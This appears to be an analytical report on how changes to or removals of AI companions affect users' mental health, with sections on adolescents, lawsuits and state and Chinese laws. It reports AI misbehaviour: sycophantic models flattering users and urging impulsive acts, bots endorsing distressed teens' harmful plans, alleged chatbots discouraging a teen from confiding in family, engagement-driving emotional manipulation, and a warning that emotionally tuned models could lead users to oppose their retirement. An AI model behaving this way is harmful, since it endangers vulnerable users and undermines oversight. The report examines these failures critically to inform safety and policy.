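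Do and colleagues could date 19 of the disruptions and find enough Reddit discussion of them to study. They collected 7,096,739 posts and comments from 44 communities, from 90 days before each disruption to 14 days after it. They used software to check each post or comment for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, then calculated the daily share that showed each sign. They used a separate word list to measure the tone of grief.

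Their method is an *interrupted time series*. Suppose the share of suicidal posts in a community has crept up from 1.7% to 2.0% over three months. A simple before-and-after comparison would blame a disruption for a rise that was already under way. An interrupted time series extends the earlier trend beyond the date of the change and measures how far the later posts depart from it. The main equation is:

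ηᵢₜ = αₚ + αᵢ + βᵢt + xᵢₜλᵢ + Dᵢₜθᵢ + Dᵢₜtψᵢ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ηᵢₜ | The expected level for disruption i on day t, where day 0 is the day of the change |
| αₚ + αᵢ | The usual level on that platform, plus this case's difference from it |
| βᵢt | The trend already under way |
| xᵢₜλᵢ | An adjustment for what was happening in three other Reddit communities, on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa |
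| Dᵢₜθᵢ | The immediate jump (D is 0 before the change and 1 from day 0) |
| Dᵢₜtψᵢ | The change in the daily trend afterwards |

The comparison communities help rule out outside causes. If a frightening news story made people all over Reddit more anxious that week, the x term should account for some of the increase.

The analysis models all 19 disruptions together. It treats each jump, θᵢ, as varying around an average, θ₀, with an adjustment for each of the four risk factors. When a disruption has little data, its estimate depends more on data from the others. For the daily shares, jumps are measured in log odds, so a jump of θ multiplies the odds by e^θ.

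### What happened to suicidal expression

For a disruption with an average mix of risk factors, the odds that a post or comment counted as suicidal rose by an estimated 11.5% (θ₀ = 0.1092, in log odds). The 95% interval runs from a 1% fall to a 25% rise (−0.0120 to 0.2259), so it includes no change.

Do and colleagues still count this as a finding because their rule allows intervals that include zero, as long as the expected share of results with the wrong sign stays below 5%. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, their analysis gives about a 96% chance that the average effect is a rise, which is suggestive but well short of settled. The odds of anxiety rose by 10.1% and those of stress by 5.8%.

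An 11.5% rise in odds is a small absolute increase when the starting rate is low. If 2.0% of posts and comments counted as suicidal before a disruption, about 2.2% would afterwards. In a community with 10,000 posts and comments a day, that means about 223 instead of 200.

Relational discontinuity made the clearest difference. The immediate change in the odds of suicidal expression was 45.6% higher for disruptions that scored high on it than for those that scored low (interval 10% to 91%). The figure is a comparison between two kinds of disruption, so it doesn't mean that suicidal expression rose by 45.6% after GPT-4o's removal or any other change.

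If the 19 disruptions had the same mix as the full 30, then by a rough calculation the odds of a post being suicidal would have risen by about 23% after those with high relational discontinuity and fallen by about 15% after the others. From a starting point of 2.0%, the share of suicidal posts would rise to about 2.5% after the first kind and fall to about 1.7% after the second.

The share of suicidal posts probably fell after the irritating update because there were more posts overall, not because people became less suicidal. When an update goes wrong, hundreds of people post complaints about bugs, so every other kind of post makes up a smaller share of the total. The same effect could hide some of the distress after more serious disruptions.

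### Support and warning

Without transition support, the immediate change in the odds of loneliness was 49.2% higher than with it. The gap then narrowed by about 3.8% a day, a rate that would close it in ten or eleven days. Lack of support was also associated with slightly more depression (7.7%), but no difference in suicidal expression met the researchers' standard.

Few companies had offered any support, and Do and colleagues counted a refund and a farewell conversation as equivalent, so we can't tell from their results which kind of help works. Companies that provide support may also handle other parts of a change better.

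When companies communicated badly, there was no immediate effect that met the standard, but depression rose faster over the following days. This is weak evidence against giving notice, because the scoring put a week's warning in the same category as several months'. The analysis also used only one date per disruption, so it couldn't separate reactions to an announcement from reactions to the change itself. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, warning people reduced their feelings of loss.

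### Reasons for caution

The software learned to recognize suicidal language from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit community for people thinking about suicide, and its flags are not diagnoses. Someone who writes "they killed her and I can't go on" after an update may be in danger or may be grieving in dramatic terms, and a program that relies on words and short phrases can't easily tell which. This could distort the main comparison, because people talk more about death when a companion disappears than when it gets a worse model. Part of the 45.6% might therefore reflect word choice rather than suicide risk. A good check would be to have people read a random sample of the flagged posts from both kinds of disruption.

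The choice of disruptions is another problem. Unless users had lost the companion or the whole service, Do and colleagues included a change only if there was a record of users reacting badly to it. The average effect is therefore probably larger than for a typical update. This rule may also have made relational discontinuity look less important than it is, because the minor changes in the study were ones that had angered users.

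The study also stops after two weeks. It found no clear change in the trend of suicidal expression during that time, so we don't know whether the rise lasted. The data would miss a user who coped for a month and then became distressed. As with the Replika posts, other news may have come out on the same day as the change.

Despite these doubts, relational discontinuity is the best available guide to which updates need the most care. De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, which used a different method, also suggest this, and checking for discontinuity requires little of a company.

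### Scoring a planned update

Suppose a companion app for adults plans to give every companion a new model on 1 March. The new model makes fewer mistakes and sounds a little more formal. It can't read the old memory files, so each companion will forget everything that happened before March. The company plans to mention this in the release notes that day.

| Risk factor | Original plan | Revised plan |
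|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | High: the shared history disappears | Low: the company delays the launch until it can carry the memories over |
| Population vulnerability | Low: the app is for adults in general | Low: nothing to change, though some users will still be in crisis |
| Communication deficit | High: users find out on the day | Low: the company explains the change four weeks ahead |
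| Transition-support deficit | High: there is none | Low: users can export their conversations and keep the old version for two months |

The company should make preserving the companion's memories its first priority, because relational discontinuity is the only factor the study links to suicidal expression. If it can't save them, it should delay the launch rather than write a kinder announcement. The four-week and two-month periods are guesses.

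An update can score low on relational discontinuity and still change a companion's personality. Do and colleagues gave the PipSqueak 2 update a low score because users kept the same characters and features, although they complained that the characters had become repetitive and no longer behaved like themselves. The company should therefore ask some long-standing users to try the new model for a week before the announcement. The most useful question to ask them is whether it still feels like the same companion. If many say no, the model isn't ready, however well it does on other tests.

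The announcement could read: "On 1 March we're changing the model behind your companion. It will keep its name and your shared memories, but it may sound more formal. You can switch back until 30 April, when we'll shut down the old version for good. Nothing you said caused this."

On 1 March, the company could switch a randomly chosen tenth of its users first and compare them with everyone else. This would be better evidence than any Reddit study, but it would detect only severe harm. With 200,000 weekly users and OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, the first tenth would include about 30 people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in an ordinary week. A rise of 11.5% would add three or four, while chance alone would typically move the number by five or six. The company should stop the release if the count doubled, but little or no change wouldn't prove that the update was safe.

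### When the old personality was harmful

This applies only if the old companion was worth keeping, and the sycophantic version of GPT-4o from April 2025 wasn't. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's account shows how such a personality can pass a company's checks. The update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seems to have weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' ratings over the testers' impressions and finished the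 release on 25 April. It began to restore the previous version three days later.

Restoring the earlier version was clearly right, and fairly easy, because it was better and few people could have grown attached to the new one in a weekend. OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as a reason to stop a launch, and to announce even subtle changes in advance. Three months later, it removed GPT-4o on the day its replacement came out.

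Changing a companion is much harder when people have loved the harmful version for a year. OpenAI regarded the newer models as an improvement partly because they did less to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment a safety concern. The warning has some merit, because users will probably fight to keep a companion that always agrees with them. The strength of their protest is therefore a poor measure of how good the companion was for them.

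But companies can also use the argument as an excuse to ignore every complaint. Many of the people in Wu's study had ordinary reasons for wanting GPT-4o, such as its style or the lack of anything equivalent. A company should judge an old personality by how it behaves, for example by testing what the old and new versions tell a user who is suicidal, or one who believes his neighbours are spying on him.

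How quickly a company should change a companion depends on the danger. If the companion has been encouraging users to harm themselves, the company should change it the same day, without notice and without letting users return to the old version, since that would restore the danger. If users are slowly coming to rely on it too much, the company has time to give a few weeks' warning and make the change gradually. In both cases it should change only what is harmful. For example, a companion can stop agreeing that a user's family despises her and still keep its name, its jokes and its memory of her dog.

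Sometimes only some users are at risk. The Italian authority was worried about children, but Luka removed erotic role-play for adults too, then restored it for those with older accounts. Better age checks might have spared many adults the loss, though no age check is perfect.

The score sheet doesn't help decide whether to make an urgent fix. Such a fix could score high on three or four factors and still be right, because the factors measure the risks of making a change, not the risks of leaving things alone. They are still useful for deciding how to make the fix. In Do and colleagues' collection, safety or regulation was behind all five changes that narrowed what users could talk about. None came with adequate notice, and four came with no transition support. Some of these changes may have been emergencies, but probably not all of them.

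Good intentions don't make the loss smaller for the user. *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (Fu, 2026) describes Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. She lost him when Chinese companies withdrew companions to comply with new rules. She cried for days and never got to say goodbye.

After an urgent fix, some users will have acted on what the old version told them. One may have stopped speaking to her sister because her companion kept agreeing that the sister hated her. The company owes her both an explanation and a correction, much as a carmaker writes to owners about faulty brakes. It could say: "Until yesterday, your companion agreed with people too readily, including when they were upset or thinking of hurting themselves. We've changed that. If it encouraged you to cut someone off or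 stop getting help, please talk it over with a person you trust. If you're thinking about suicide, you can call or text 988 now."

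## Are adolescents more vulnerable, and how good is the evidence?

In November 2025, Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The company wanted to protect teenagers, but the change also ended relationships that some of them cared about. Whether it was a good decision depends partly on whether teenagers are more easily harmed than adults, either by companions or by losing them.

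There is fairly good evidence that suicides among young people often come shortly after a conflict. Evidence on whether teenagers feel rejection more strongly than adults is mixed. Very little of the research on either question involves AI companions.

### What comes before suicides in young people

Teenagers are less likely than adults to die by suicide. The 2016 edition of *Surveillance for Violent Deaths* (Ertl, Sheats and colleagues, 2019) gives a US suicide rate of 4.6 per 100,000 at ages 10 to 17 and 15.0 at ages 18 to 24, although the younger group's rate had risen by about half since 1999. If teenagers are more vulnerable, it must be in a narrower sense, such as the same quarrel or loss raising their risk more than it would an adult's.

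That edition covered 32 states and compared the circumstances of suicides in the two age groups. The percentages are shares of the deaths for which investigators recorded at least one circumstance (814 in the younger group and 2,478 in the older).

| Circumstance | Ages 10–17 | Ages 18–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed mental health problem | 46.3% | 45.7% |
| Crisis in the previous or next two weeks | 38.9% | 31.5% |
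| Family relationship problem | 32.6% | 11.9% |
| School problem | 26.0% | 4.7% |
| Intimate partner problem | 25.1% | 32.9% |
| Argument or conflict | 24.8% | 21.6% |

Family problems were nearly three times as common in the younger group, while arguments in general were only slightly more common. Most 14-year-olds live with their parents and go to school, and many 22-year-olds do neither, so the two groups would have different problems even if they were equally sensitive to them. These records are a good guide to what teenagers' crises are about, but they can't show that a quarrel is more dangerous at 15 than at 25.

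Newer national figures for this age group are hard to find. *Youth Suicide and Preceding Mental Health Diagnosis* covers 40,618 US suicides at ages 10 to 24 and reports partner problems in 25.2% and family problems in 13.3%. More than half of those who died were 20 or older, so these averages are weak evidence about schoolchildren. Figures from the North Carolina Division of Public Health for 2014 to 2023 show that 45% to 47% of youth suicides involved a recent crisis, slightly above the national figure for 2016.

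Family problems are also a common recorded cause of youth suicide in other countries. *Suicide among children and adolescents in India* reports that officials attributed about a quarter of suicides among under-18s between 2014 and 2023 to family problems. *Child and Adolescent Suicides in Turkey (2004–2023)* found that family discord was the most commonly recorded cause. Both sets of records assign deaths to a main cause, which is poor practice because nearly every suicide has several. They are better read as lists of what officials noticed.

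The English review *Suicide in Children and Young People* (Sleap, Williams and colleagues, 2021) covers 91 suicides that local panels had examined. The panels recorded household problems, such as parental separation or a relative's illness, in 69% of cases, a significant personal loss in 62% and bullying in 23%. Most cases (89%) involved more than one adverse factor, and 36% of the young people had never been in contact with mental health services.

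The losses could have happened at any time in the child's life, so many were risk factors rather than immediate triggers. They also included losing friends after moving home or changing schools. The review had no comparison group, and many children who never become suicidal have changed schools or seen their parents separate.

### Arguments at home and confiscated phones

Erin Orlins and colleagues read investigators' accounts of 197 US suicides from 2017 that involved a conflict, all among people aged 9 to 17. According to ACAMH's summary, *What are the characteristics of arguments that precede youth suicide?*, 79% of the deaths came within 24 hours of the argument, and 70% of the arguments were with a family member.

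The researchers studied only deaths for which someone had mentioned an argument, so the 79% doesn't mean that most youth suicides follow an argument within a day. Police and relatives are also more likely to mention an argument from the night before the death than one from a month earlier.

Technology was a main or secondary reason for the argument in almost a quarter of the cases. These accounts more often described an adult restricting the young person's access to a device than cyberbullying, which few mentioned.

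Annor, Zwald and colleagues (2018) found something similar in *Characteristics of and Precipitating Circumstances Surrounding Suicide Among Persons Aged 10–17 Years*, which covers 150 young people who died by suicide in Utah between 2011 and 2015. Of these, 83 (55%) had recently been through a crisis, most often in the family. Among the 142 whose circumstances were known, 18 (about 13%) had a family conflict in their last week that led to or resulted from a restriction on technology.

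Annor and colleagues suggest several explanations for the link with technology. A teenager without a phone may lose contact with friends, or may be upset at losing the device itself. The problem may also be whatever the teenager was punished for, such as bad grades. Parents often confiscate phones, so the 13% figure can't show that doing so raises the risk unless we also know how often it happens to other teenagers.

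A teenager's phone may now hold a companion that they talk to every night. Taking the phone away during an argument would also cut off that contact without notice. Nobody has studied this, and it doesn't mean that parents should never confiscate a phone. But if a teenager already seems distressed, it would be sensible for parents to ask about suicidal thoughts when they take the phone, and to leave the teenager some way to reach a friend or a crisis line such as 988.

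### Suicides and accidents compared

The best evidence on what triggers suicide in this age group comes from a Norwegian study, because it had a comparison group. For *Suicide or accident?*, Freuchen, Kjelsberg and Grøholt (2012) interviewed the parents of 42 young people who had died by suicide before they turned 16. They asked the same questions of the parents of 42 who had died in accidents at similar ages.

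| Reported by parents | Suicides | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| A conflict with parents, school, friends or others | 59% | 12% |
| A loss that affected the child emotionally | 50% | 17% |
| Bullying | 29% | 14% |
| A suicide in the family or local community | 43% | 2% |

The odds ratio for conflict was 10.4, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 32.1. The difference in bullying could easily be due to chance in a study this small.

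Of the 24 young people who had been in a conflict, 16 died within hours of it and three more within a week. The other five had been in long-running conflicts. The parents considered most of the conflicts minor. These young people had shown fewer warning signs than studies of older adolescents usually report, and only four of the 42 met the criteria for depression.

The main reason for doubt is that the evidence relies on parents' memories. The deaths happened between 1993 and 2004 and the interviews took place between 2007 and 2009, so some parents were recalling a day more than ten years earlier. Parents whose child died by suicide will have gone over that day many times in search of a reason, so they have much more cause to remember an argument at breakfast than parents whose child was hit by a car.

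This bias would have to be very strong to explain the whole result. If parents in the accident group had forgotten half of the conflicts, making the true number ten rather than five, the odds ratio would fall from 10.4 to about 4.5, which is still a large association. But fewer than half of the invited families took part, and Freuchen and colleagues warn against generalising from their results.

The study is decent evidence that conflict can be a trigger at this age and that the danger may follow within hours. It had no adult group, so it can't show that young people are more sensitive to conflict than adults. The earlier adolescent studies that Scott and colleagues summarise had conflicting results on targeted rejection.

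If the finding about minor conflicts is right, a companion shouldn't judge a teenager's risk by how serious the quarrel sounds. "Mum's being unfair about Saturday" is nearly always just a complaint, but if the teenager adds that there is no point in anything, the companion should ask about suicide in that conversation rather than wait.

### Do teenagers feel rejection more than adults?

Experiments have produced mixed evidence on whether rejection hurts more in adolescence, when friends become more important. These experiments used Cyberball, a ball-tossing game in which the other players stop throwing to the participant.

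Two early studies supported the idea that adolescents are more vulnerable to exclusion than adults. *Social exclusion affects working memory performance in young adolescent girls* (Fuhrmann, Casey and colleagues, 2019) describes one in which exclusion lowered mood and raised anxiety in girls aged 11 to 13, lowered only mood in those aged 14 and 15, and changed neither in adults. In the other, exclusion threatened needs such as belonging more in people aged 13 to 22 than in those aged 22 to 27.

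The adults in the first study were unaffected, which is odd because being left out of Cyberball normally upsets adults a good deal. The age difference may therefore be partly due to an unusual group of adults.

Fuhrmann and colleagues expected to confirm that exclusion lowers mood more in adolescents than in adults. They tested 98 girls and women aged 10 to 38. Each played one game in which the other players included her and one in which they excluded her. Exclusion lowered mood in every age group, but no more in adolescents than in adults.

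The researchers did find an age difference in working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. After exclusion, girls aged 10 to 14 made more mistakes on a task with numbers, while the older groups did not. This evidence is fragile because the gap between the youngest girls and the adults was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and the overall age effect just missed significance when the researchers used exact ages instead of three groups. A second memory task showed no effect at any age.

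The study was also small, with 36 young adolescents and 27 adults, so it would probably have missed a moderate difference in how much exclusion affected the two groups' moods. By a rough calculation, groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large.

Hartgerink and colleagues had far more data, from 120 studies, and found that the effect of exclusion did not depend on age. But they compared the average ages of whole samples, which is an imprecise way to look for an adolescent peak. This method works best when many of the samples are young, and Engelskirchen, Asbrand and Tuschen-Caffier (2025) point out in *Investigating social exclusion, affect and emotion regulation in young people* that most research on exclusion has used adults.

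Exclusion may threaten different psychological needs at different ages. *On-line ostracism affects children differently from adolescents and adults*, by Abrams, Weick and colleagues, found that exclusion lowered mood in children aged 8 and 9, adolescents aged 13 and 14, and adults. It threatened self-esteem most in the children, while in the adolescents it mainly reduced the sense of belonging. According to the British Psychological Society, mood fell similarly at every age, and all the measures recovered fully after a final round that included everyone.

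Cyberball may be too artificial to reveal age differences. *Experiencing Peer Exclusion in 3D* compared it with a more realistic version in virtual reality, and adolescents reacted more strongly than children only in the virtual reality version. The study included no adults, so it doesn't settle whether adolescents react more strongly than adults, but it is a reason not to treat the failures to find a difference as proof that none exists.

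Perhaps the more important difference is what people conclude from a rejection. In an experiment, 107 people aged 10 to 23 predicted whether their peers would like them, then found out. After a rejection, adolescents thought less of themselves, while adults thought slightly better of themselves and less of the people who had rejected them. If this holds up, teenagers may be more likely than adults to turn a rejection into a belief about their own worth, a step that raises the risk of suicide according to both leading theories.

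Some teenagers are also much more sensitive to rejection than others. Psychologists use the term *rejection sensitivity* for a tendency to expect rejection anxiously and react strongly to it, and Engelskirchen and colleagues cite research that links it to depression and anxiety. Age groups are difficult to compare because the questionnaires differ. When Engelskirchen and colleagues studied 73 people aged 14 to 21, they asked those under 18 about different social situations than they asked the older participants about.

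Depression may change how teenagers respond to people who exclude them. *Experimental investigations of social exclusion among adolescents with psychiatric disorders* describes a German study of 60 adolescents aged about 13. After Cyberball, those with few depressive symptoms were more sensitive to the happy faces of players who had included them, while those with many symptoms were more sensitive to the happy faces of players who had excluded them. The study is small and its result is hard to interpret, but a teenager who keeps seeking approval from whoever rejected them would be in a difficult position if a companion refused them something.

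None of these experiments tested rejection by a machine. Fuhrmann and colleagues told participants that the other players were real and left out the six who didn't believe it. So we don't know whether a 13-year-old takes rejection by a chatbot more personally than a 30-year-old does, which is the comparison that matters most here.

### How teenagers use companions

Estimates of teenage use depend heavily on the question asked, as they do for adults. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Respondents could count general chatbots if they used them as companions, and many were probably just curious.

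In a Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2025, published as *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 12% of teenagers said they had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 16% for casual conversation. Pew later found that 10% of adults, and 20% of adults under 30, had used them for emotional support or advice. Teenagers use chatbots more than adults do overall, but not obviously more for support.

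McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 for *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*. About 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and 93% of those found the advice helpful. In the Common Sense survey, 39% of users had applied social skills they had practised with a companion, and 80% spent more time with friends than with companions.

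These benefits matter, especially to a teenager who can't talk to anyone at home. But they are self-reported, and people also rate flattering replies as better than critical ones. A third of the companion users in the Common Sense survey had discussed something serious with a companion instead of a person. Some of them might otherwise have told nobody, but others might have talked to a parent.

Studies that follow the same teenagers over time can help show which comes first, distress or heavy use. *AI Technology Panic* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice. The share showing signs of dependence on AI rose from 17% to 24%. Anxiety and depression at the first survey predicted dependence at the second, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression.

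This finding supports the idea that unhappy teenagers turn to AI, and it is a reason not to blame AI for every correlation between its use and unhappiness. It doesn't show that companions are safe, because the study covered every kind of AI, did not measure suicidal behaviour, and could have missed harm to a small group of heavy users. Researchers still need a study that follows teenagers who use companions for a year or more and records suicidal thoughts, break-ups and changes to the companion.

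### When researchers pose as distressed teenagers

Tests with invented teenagers show how products behave, which surveys can't. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), the psychiatrist Andrew Clark tested ten therapy and companion bots by posing as three troubled teenagers. Between them, the teenagers made six bad proposals to each bot. The bots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals (32%), and no bot opposed all six.

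Nine of the ten chatbots supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month, making it the proposal they endorsed most often. None supported a boy's wish to try cocaine, which suggests that they were better at recognising a forbidden topic than a harmful plan. The girl's plan sounds like rest, but it would cut her off from the people who might notice that she was getting worse.

The test was small, with one adult playing three parts, and companies have since replaced many of the models. The Common Sense Media reviewers who posed as teenagers found much the same weakness. These tests are good evidence that such failures happened, but we can't tell from them how often the failures happen to real teenagers or what the teenagers do next.

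### What three families allege

Much of the public concern about teenagers comes from lawsuits. The claims below are allegations, and no court filing can fully describe the history behind each death.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October. She alleges that he became dependent on the app, that its characters drew him into sexual and romantic conversations, and that it failed to respond properly when he mentioned suicide. Character.AI denied liability and argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected its characters' words. Google said it had no part in designing or running the app. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed.

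Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023. Her family sued Character.AI in September 2025, alleging that she repeatedly told one of its characters about her suicidal thoughts, and that the app kept her talking without directing her to help or alerting an adult. Character.AI said it cared about users' safety and had invested heavily in it. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the Garcia case and others in Colorado, New York and Texas, so no jury decided whether the claims were true.

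Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that he had thought about suicide for years before using ChatGPT, that he had bypassed its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

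OpenAI's last point is weaker than it sounds, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still do harm in its other messages. But if he had been suicidal for years, it is harder to know what would have happened without the chatbot.

In cases like these, the chat records can show what a companion said, which most research on precipitants can't. If a companion discouraged a suicidal teenager from talking to his parents, that was wrong whether or not it changed the outcome. But lawyers choose strong cases, and people don't sue over conversations that helped, so three lawsuits can't show how often companions harm teenagers or whether teenagers are at greater risk than adults.

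### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit gradually. It introduced new age checks and directed teenagers to outside services for emotional support. Teenagers could still use other features, including a new one called Stories, in which they make choices in a tale.

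This ending was fairly well planned. Teenagers knew the reason for it and had nearly four weeks' notice, while Soulmate's users got one week. The falling time limit resembles the gradual ending a therapist might plan, but nobody had tested whether rationing helps someone let go of a companion or makes them value the remaining hours more. A story with a few choices also doesn't replace a character that remembers what happened at school.

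Some teenagers posted online that they were angry or heartbroken about losing characters they had talked to for months. Others said they were disappointed but thought the company was right, and a few hoped the ban would free them from what they called an addiction. People who post are not typical, so we can't tell from these posts which reaction was most common. But they do suggest that the same teenager can feel both loss and relief at a ban.

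Do and colleagues compared disruptions on different platforms and found no effect of population vulnerability that met their standard. This offers little reassurance about teenagers, because they scored each disruption as a whole on whether it affected a vulnerable group and did not compare teenagers with adults. Few of the disruptions scored high.

Adults' posts could also hide a change among teenagers. Suppose teenagers write a tenth of the posts in a community, and 2% of posts are suicidal among both teenagers and adults. If that rate rose to 3% among teenagers after a ban but stayed the same among adults, the overall rate would rise only from 2.0% to 2.1%. Few studies could distinguish that rise from chance, even though the rate among teenagers would have increased by half.

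Character.AI could use its own records to compare 17-year-olds, who lost open-ended chat when the ban took effect, with 18-year-olds, who kept it and are otherwise much alike. Before and after a change like this, the company could also invite users of both ages to answer a few questions about mood, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, with urgent help for anyone who needed it. Some 17-year-olds would have lied about their age and others would have moved to another app, which would make the comparison less reliable. It would still be a much better test of whether the ban protected teenagers than anything published about it so far.

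## What should companies and lawmakers be obliged to do?

Character.AI gave its teenage users nearly four weeks' notice before it ended their open-ended chats. California's first law on companion chatbots took effect five weeks after the chats ended, but it still allowed companies to end such chats without notice. Lawmakers have mostly told companies what to do when a user mentions suicide, and have paid much less attention to what happens when a company takes a companion away.

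### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars companies from running a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicidal content. The protocol must refer users of any age who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed another law, SB 1119, officially called Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Adam Raine's family was campaigning for such a law two weeks earlier, according to CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*. Most of the law's duties begin on 1 July 2027 and protect users under 18, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). By default, a child's companion must not keep memories between conversations, send push notifications or run for more than one hour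 at a time or two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The company must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from discouraging breaks or claiming to have emotions.

SB 1119 also deletes the earlier law's rules for minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. It sets no later date for the deletion, so those rules appear to lapse on 1 January 2027, six months before their replacements take effect.

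New York has two laws on AI companions. The 2025 law requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day (AGORA, *New York Senate Bill S3008C*, 2025). The second law bars companies from offering minors twelve features, including flattery, emotional appeals, personal opinions and any suggestion of a personal relationship with the user (New York State Senate, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*, 2026). Companies may offer these features to adults only after checking their age. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

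The ban on opinions affects how a companion can disagree. If a 15-year-old asks it to agree that everyone she knows is worthless, replying "I don't think they're worthless" gives an opinion and probably breaks the rule. "One bad fight doesn't make everyone worthless" makes the same point and is probably allowed, so companies can work around the ban.

New York's limit on memory is more worrying. A minor's companion may not use anything about the user's health or personal life that it learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. If a girl says on Monday that she wants to die, the companion apparently can't ask on Wednesday how she is. The limit would also make it harder to detect a crisis that builds up over weeks. California's limit on memory has an exception for information needed to keep the child safe. New York's attorney general can write regulations under the law and should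 use them to add the same exception, if that power extends far enough.

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, says in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) that several of New York's categories are too vague to show where ordinary responsiveness ends and illegal behaviour begins. A cautious company might therefore make its chatbot cold with every teenager.

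Oregon and Washington also have new laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027. The most useful provision described in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) is Oregon's requirement that companies have a plan, based on clinical best practice, for further intervention if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. This addresses a fault that auditors found in one model, which became less likely to invite users to keep talking as those users showed more signs of risk. The protocol that Washington requires must also cover eating disorders.

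Washington and Oregon both limit how companies can keep users engaged, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Intelligibberish's *States Are Racing to Regulate AI Chatbots for Minors After Teen Suicides* (2026) reports that an early version of Washington's bill would have barred chatbots from simulating distress to keep people talking. Oregon bars companies from letting chatbots simulate romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*.

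China has gone furthest in regulating how relationships with AI companions end. Its rules on human-like interactive services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, require a company to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave and forbid it from continuing the conversation to keep them there. The company must also tell users in advance if it is going to close, and let them copy their chat records. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the rules in English, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) gives the full text in Japanese translation.

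| Law | Users at risk of suicide | Leaving | Notice of a change or closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Protocol and crisis referral, for all ages | Nothing | Nothing |
| California, SB 1119 | For children, also a parental alert or direct access to a helpline if danger is imminent | For children, no discouraging breaks or pressing them to return often | Nothing for users, but the company must assess risks to children before a major change |
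| New York, 2025 | Detection and crisis referral, for all ages | Nothing | Nothing |
| New York, 2026 | For minors, no content that promotes or facilitates suicide | For minors, no emotional appeals | Nothing |
| China | Calming replies and help, plus contact with a guardian or emergency contact if life is at risk | Easy exit, with no obstruction | Advance notice of closure if possible. For major changes, only an assessment for the regulator |

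Even China's rule on notice is weak. It sets no minimum period, so a company could announce a closure and complete it on the same day. None of the five laws requires a company to tell users that their companion's personality is about to change.

The fines in China are also small. The maximum is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, for a violation that endangers someone's life or health and leads to harm. The power to shut a service down probably matters more to a large company.

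### Federal action

Congress has done little so far. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that a House committee passed the KIDS Act, a package of bills that would require breaks after three hours of uninterrupted chatbot use and set mental health safeguards. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in September 2025 and ordered seven companies to explain how they test companions and protect children. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults.

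President Trump's executive order of December 2025 was meant to override state AI laws. According to slides from the law firm FKKS, the order doesn't cancel any state law by itself and would leave child-safety laws alone. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, found that several states concentrated on minors because of this exemption. That may help explain why American laws protect minors but not adults from emotional appeals, even though the evidence on manipulative goodbyes comes from adults.

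### What advocates and companies want

The Jed Foundation, an American charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, wants companies to keep AI companions away from minors. In its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry*, it argues that simulated friendship makes young people slower to seek help and undermines their real relationships. It would apply the ban to any emotionally responsive chatbot, which could include general assistants. The letter doesn't explain how a company should end the relationships that teenagers already have.

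Public Citizen's *Model State Law* targets features rather than whole products. For minors, it would restrict chatbots that simulate feelings, play the role of a friend or therapist, or encourage users to return for companionship.

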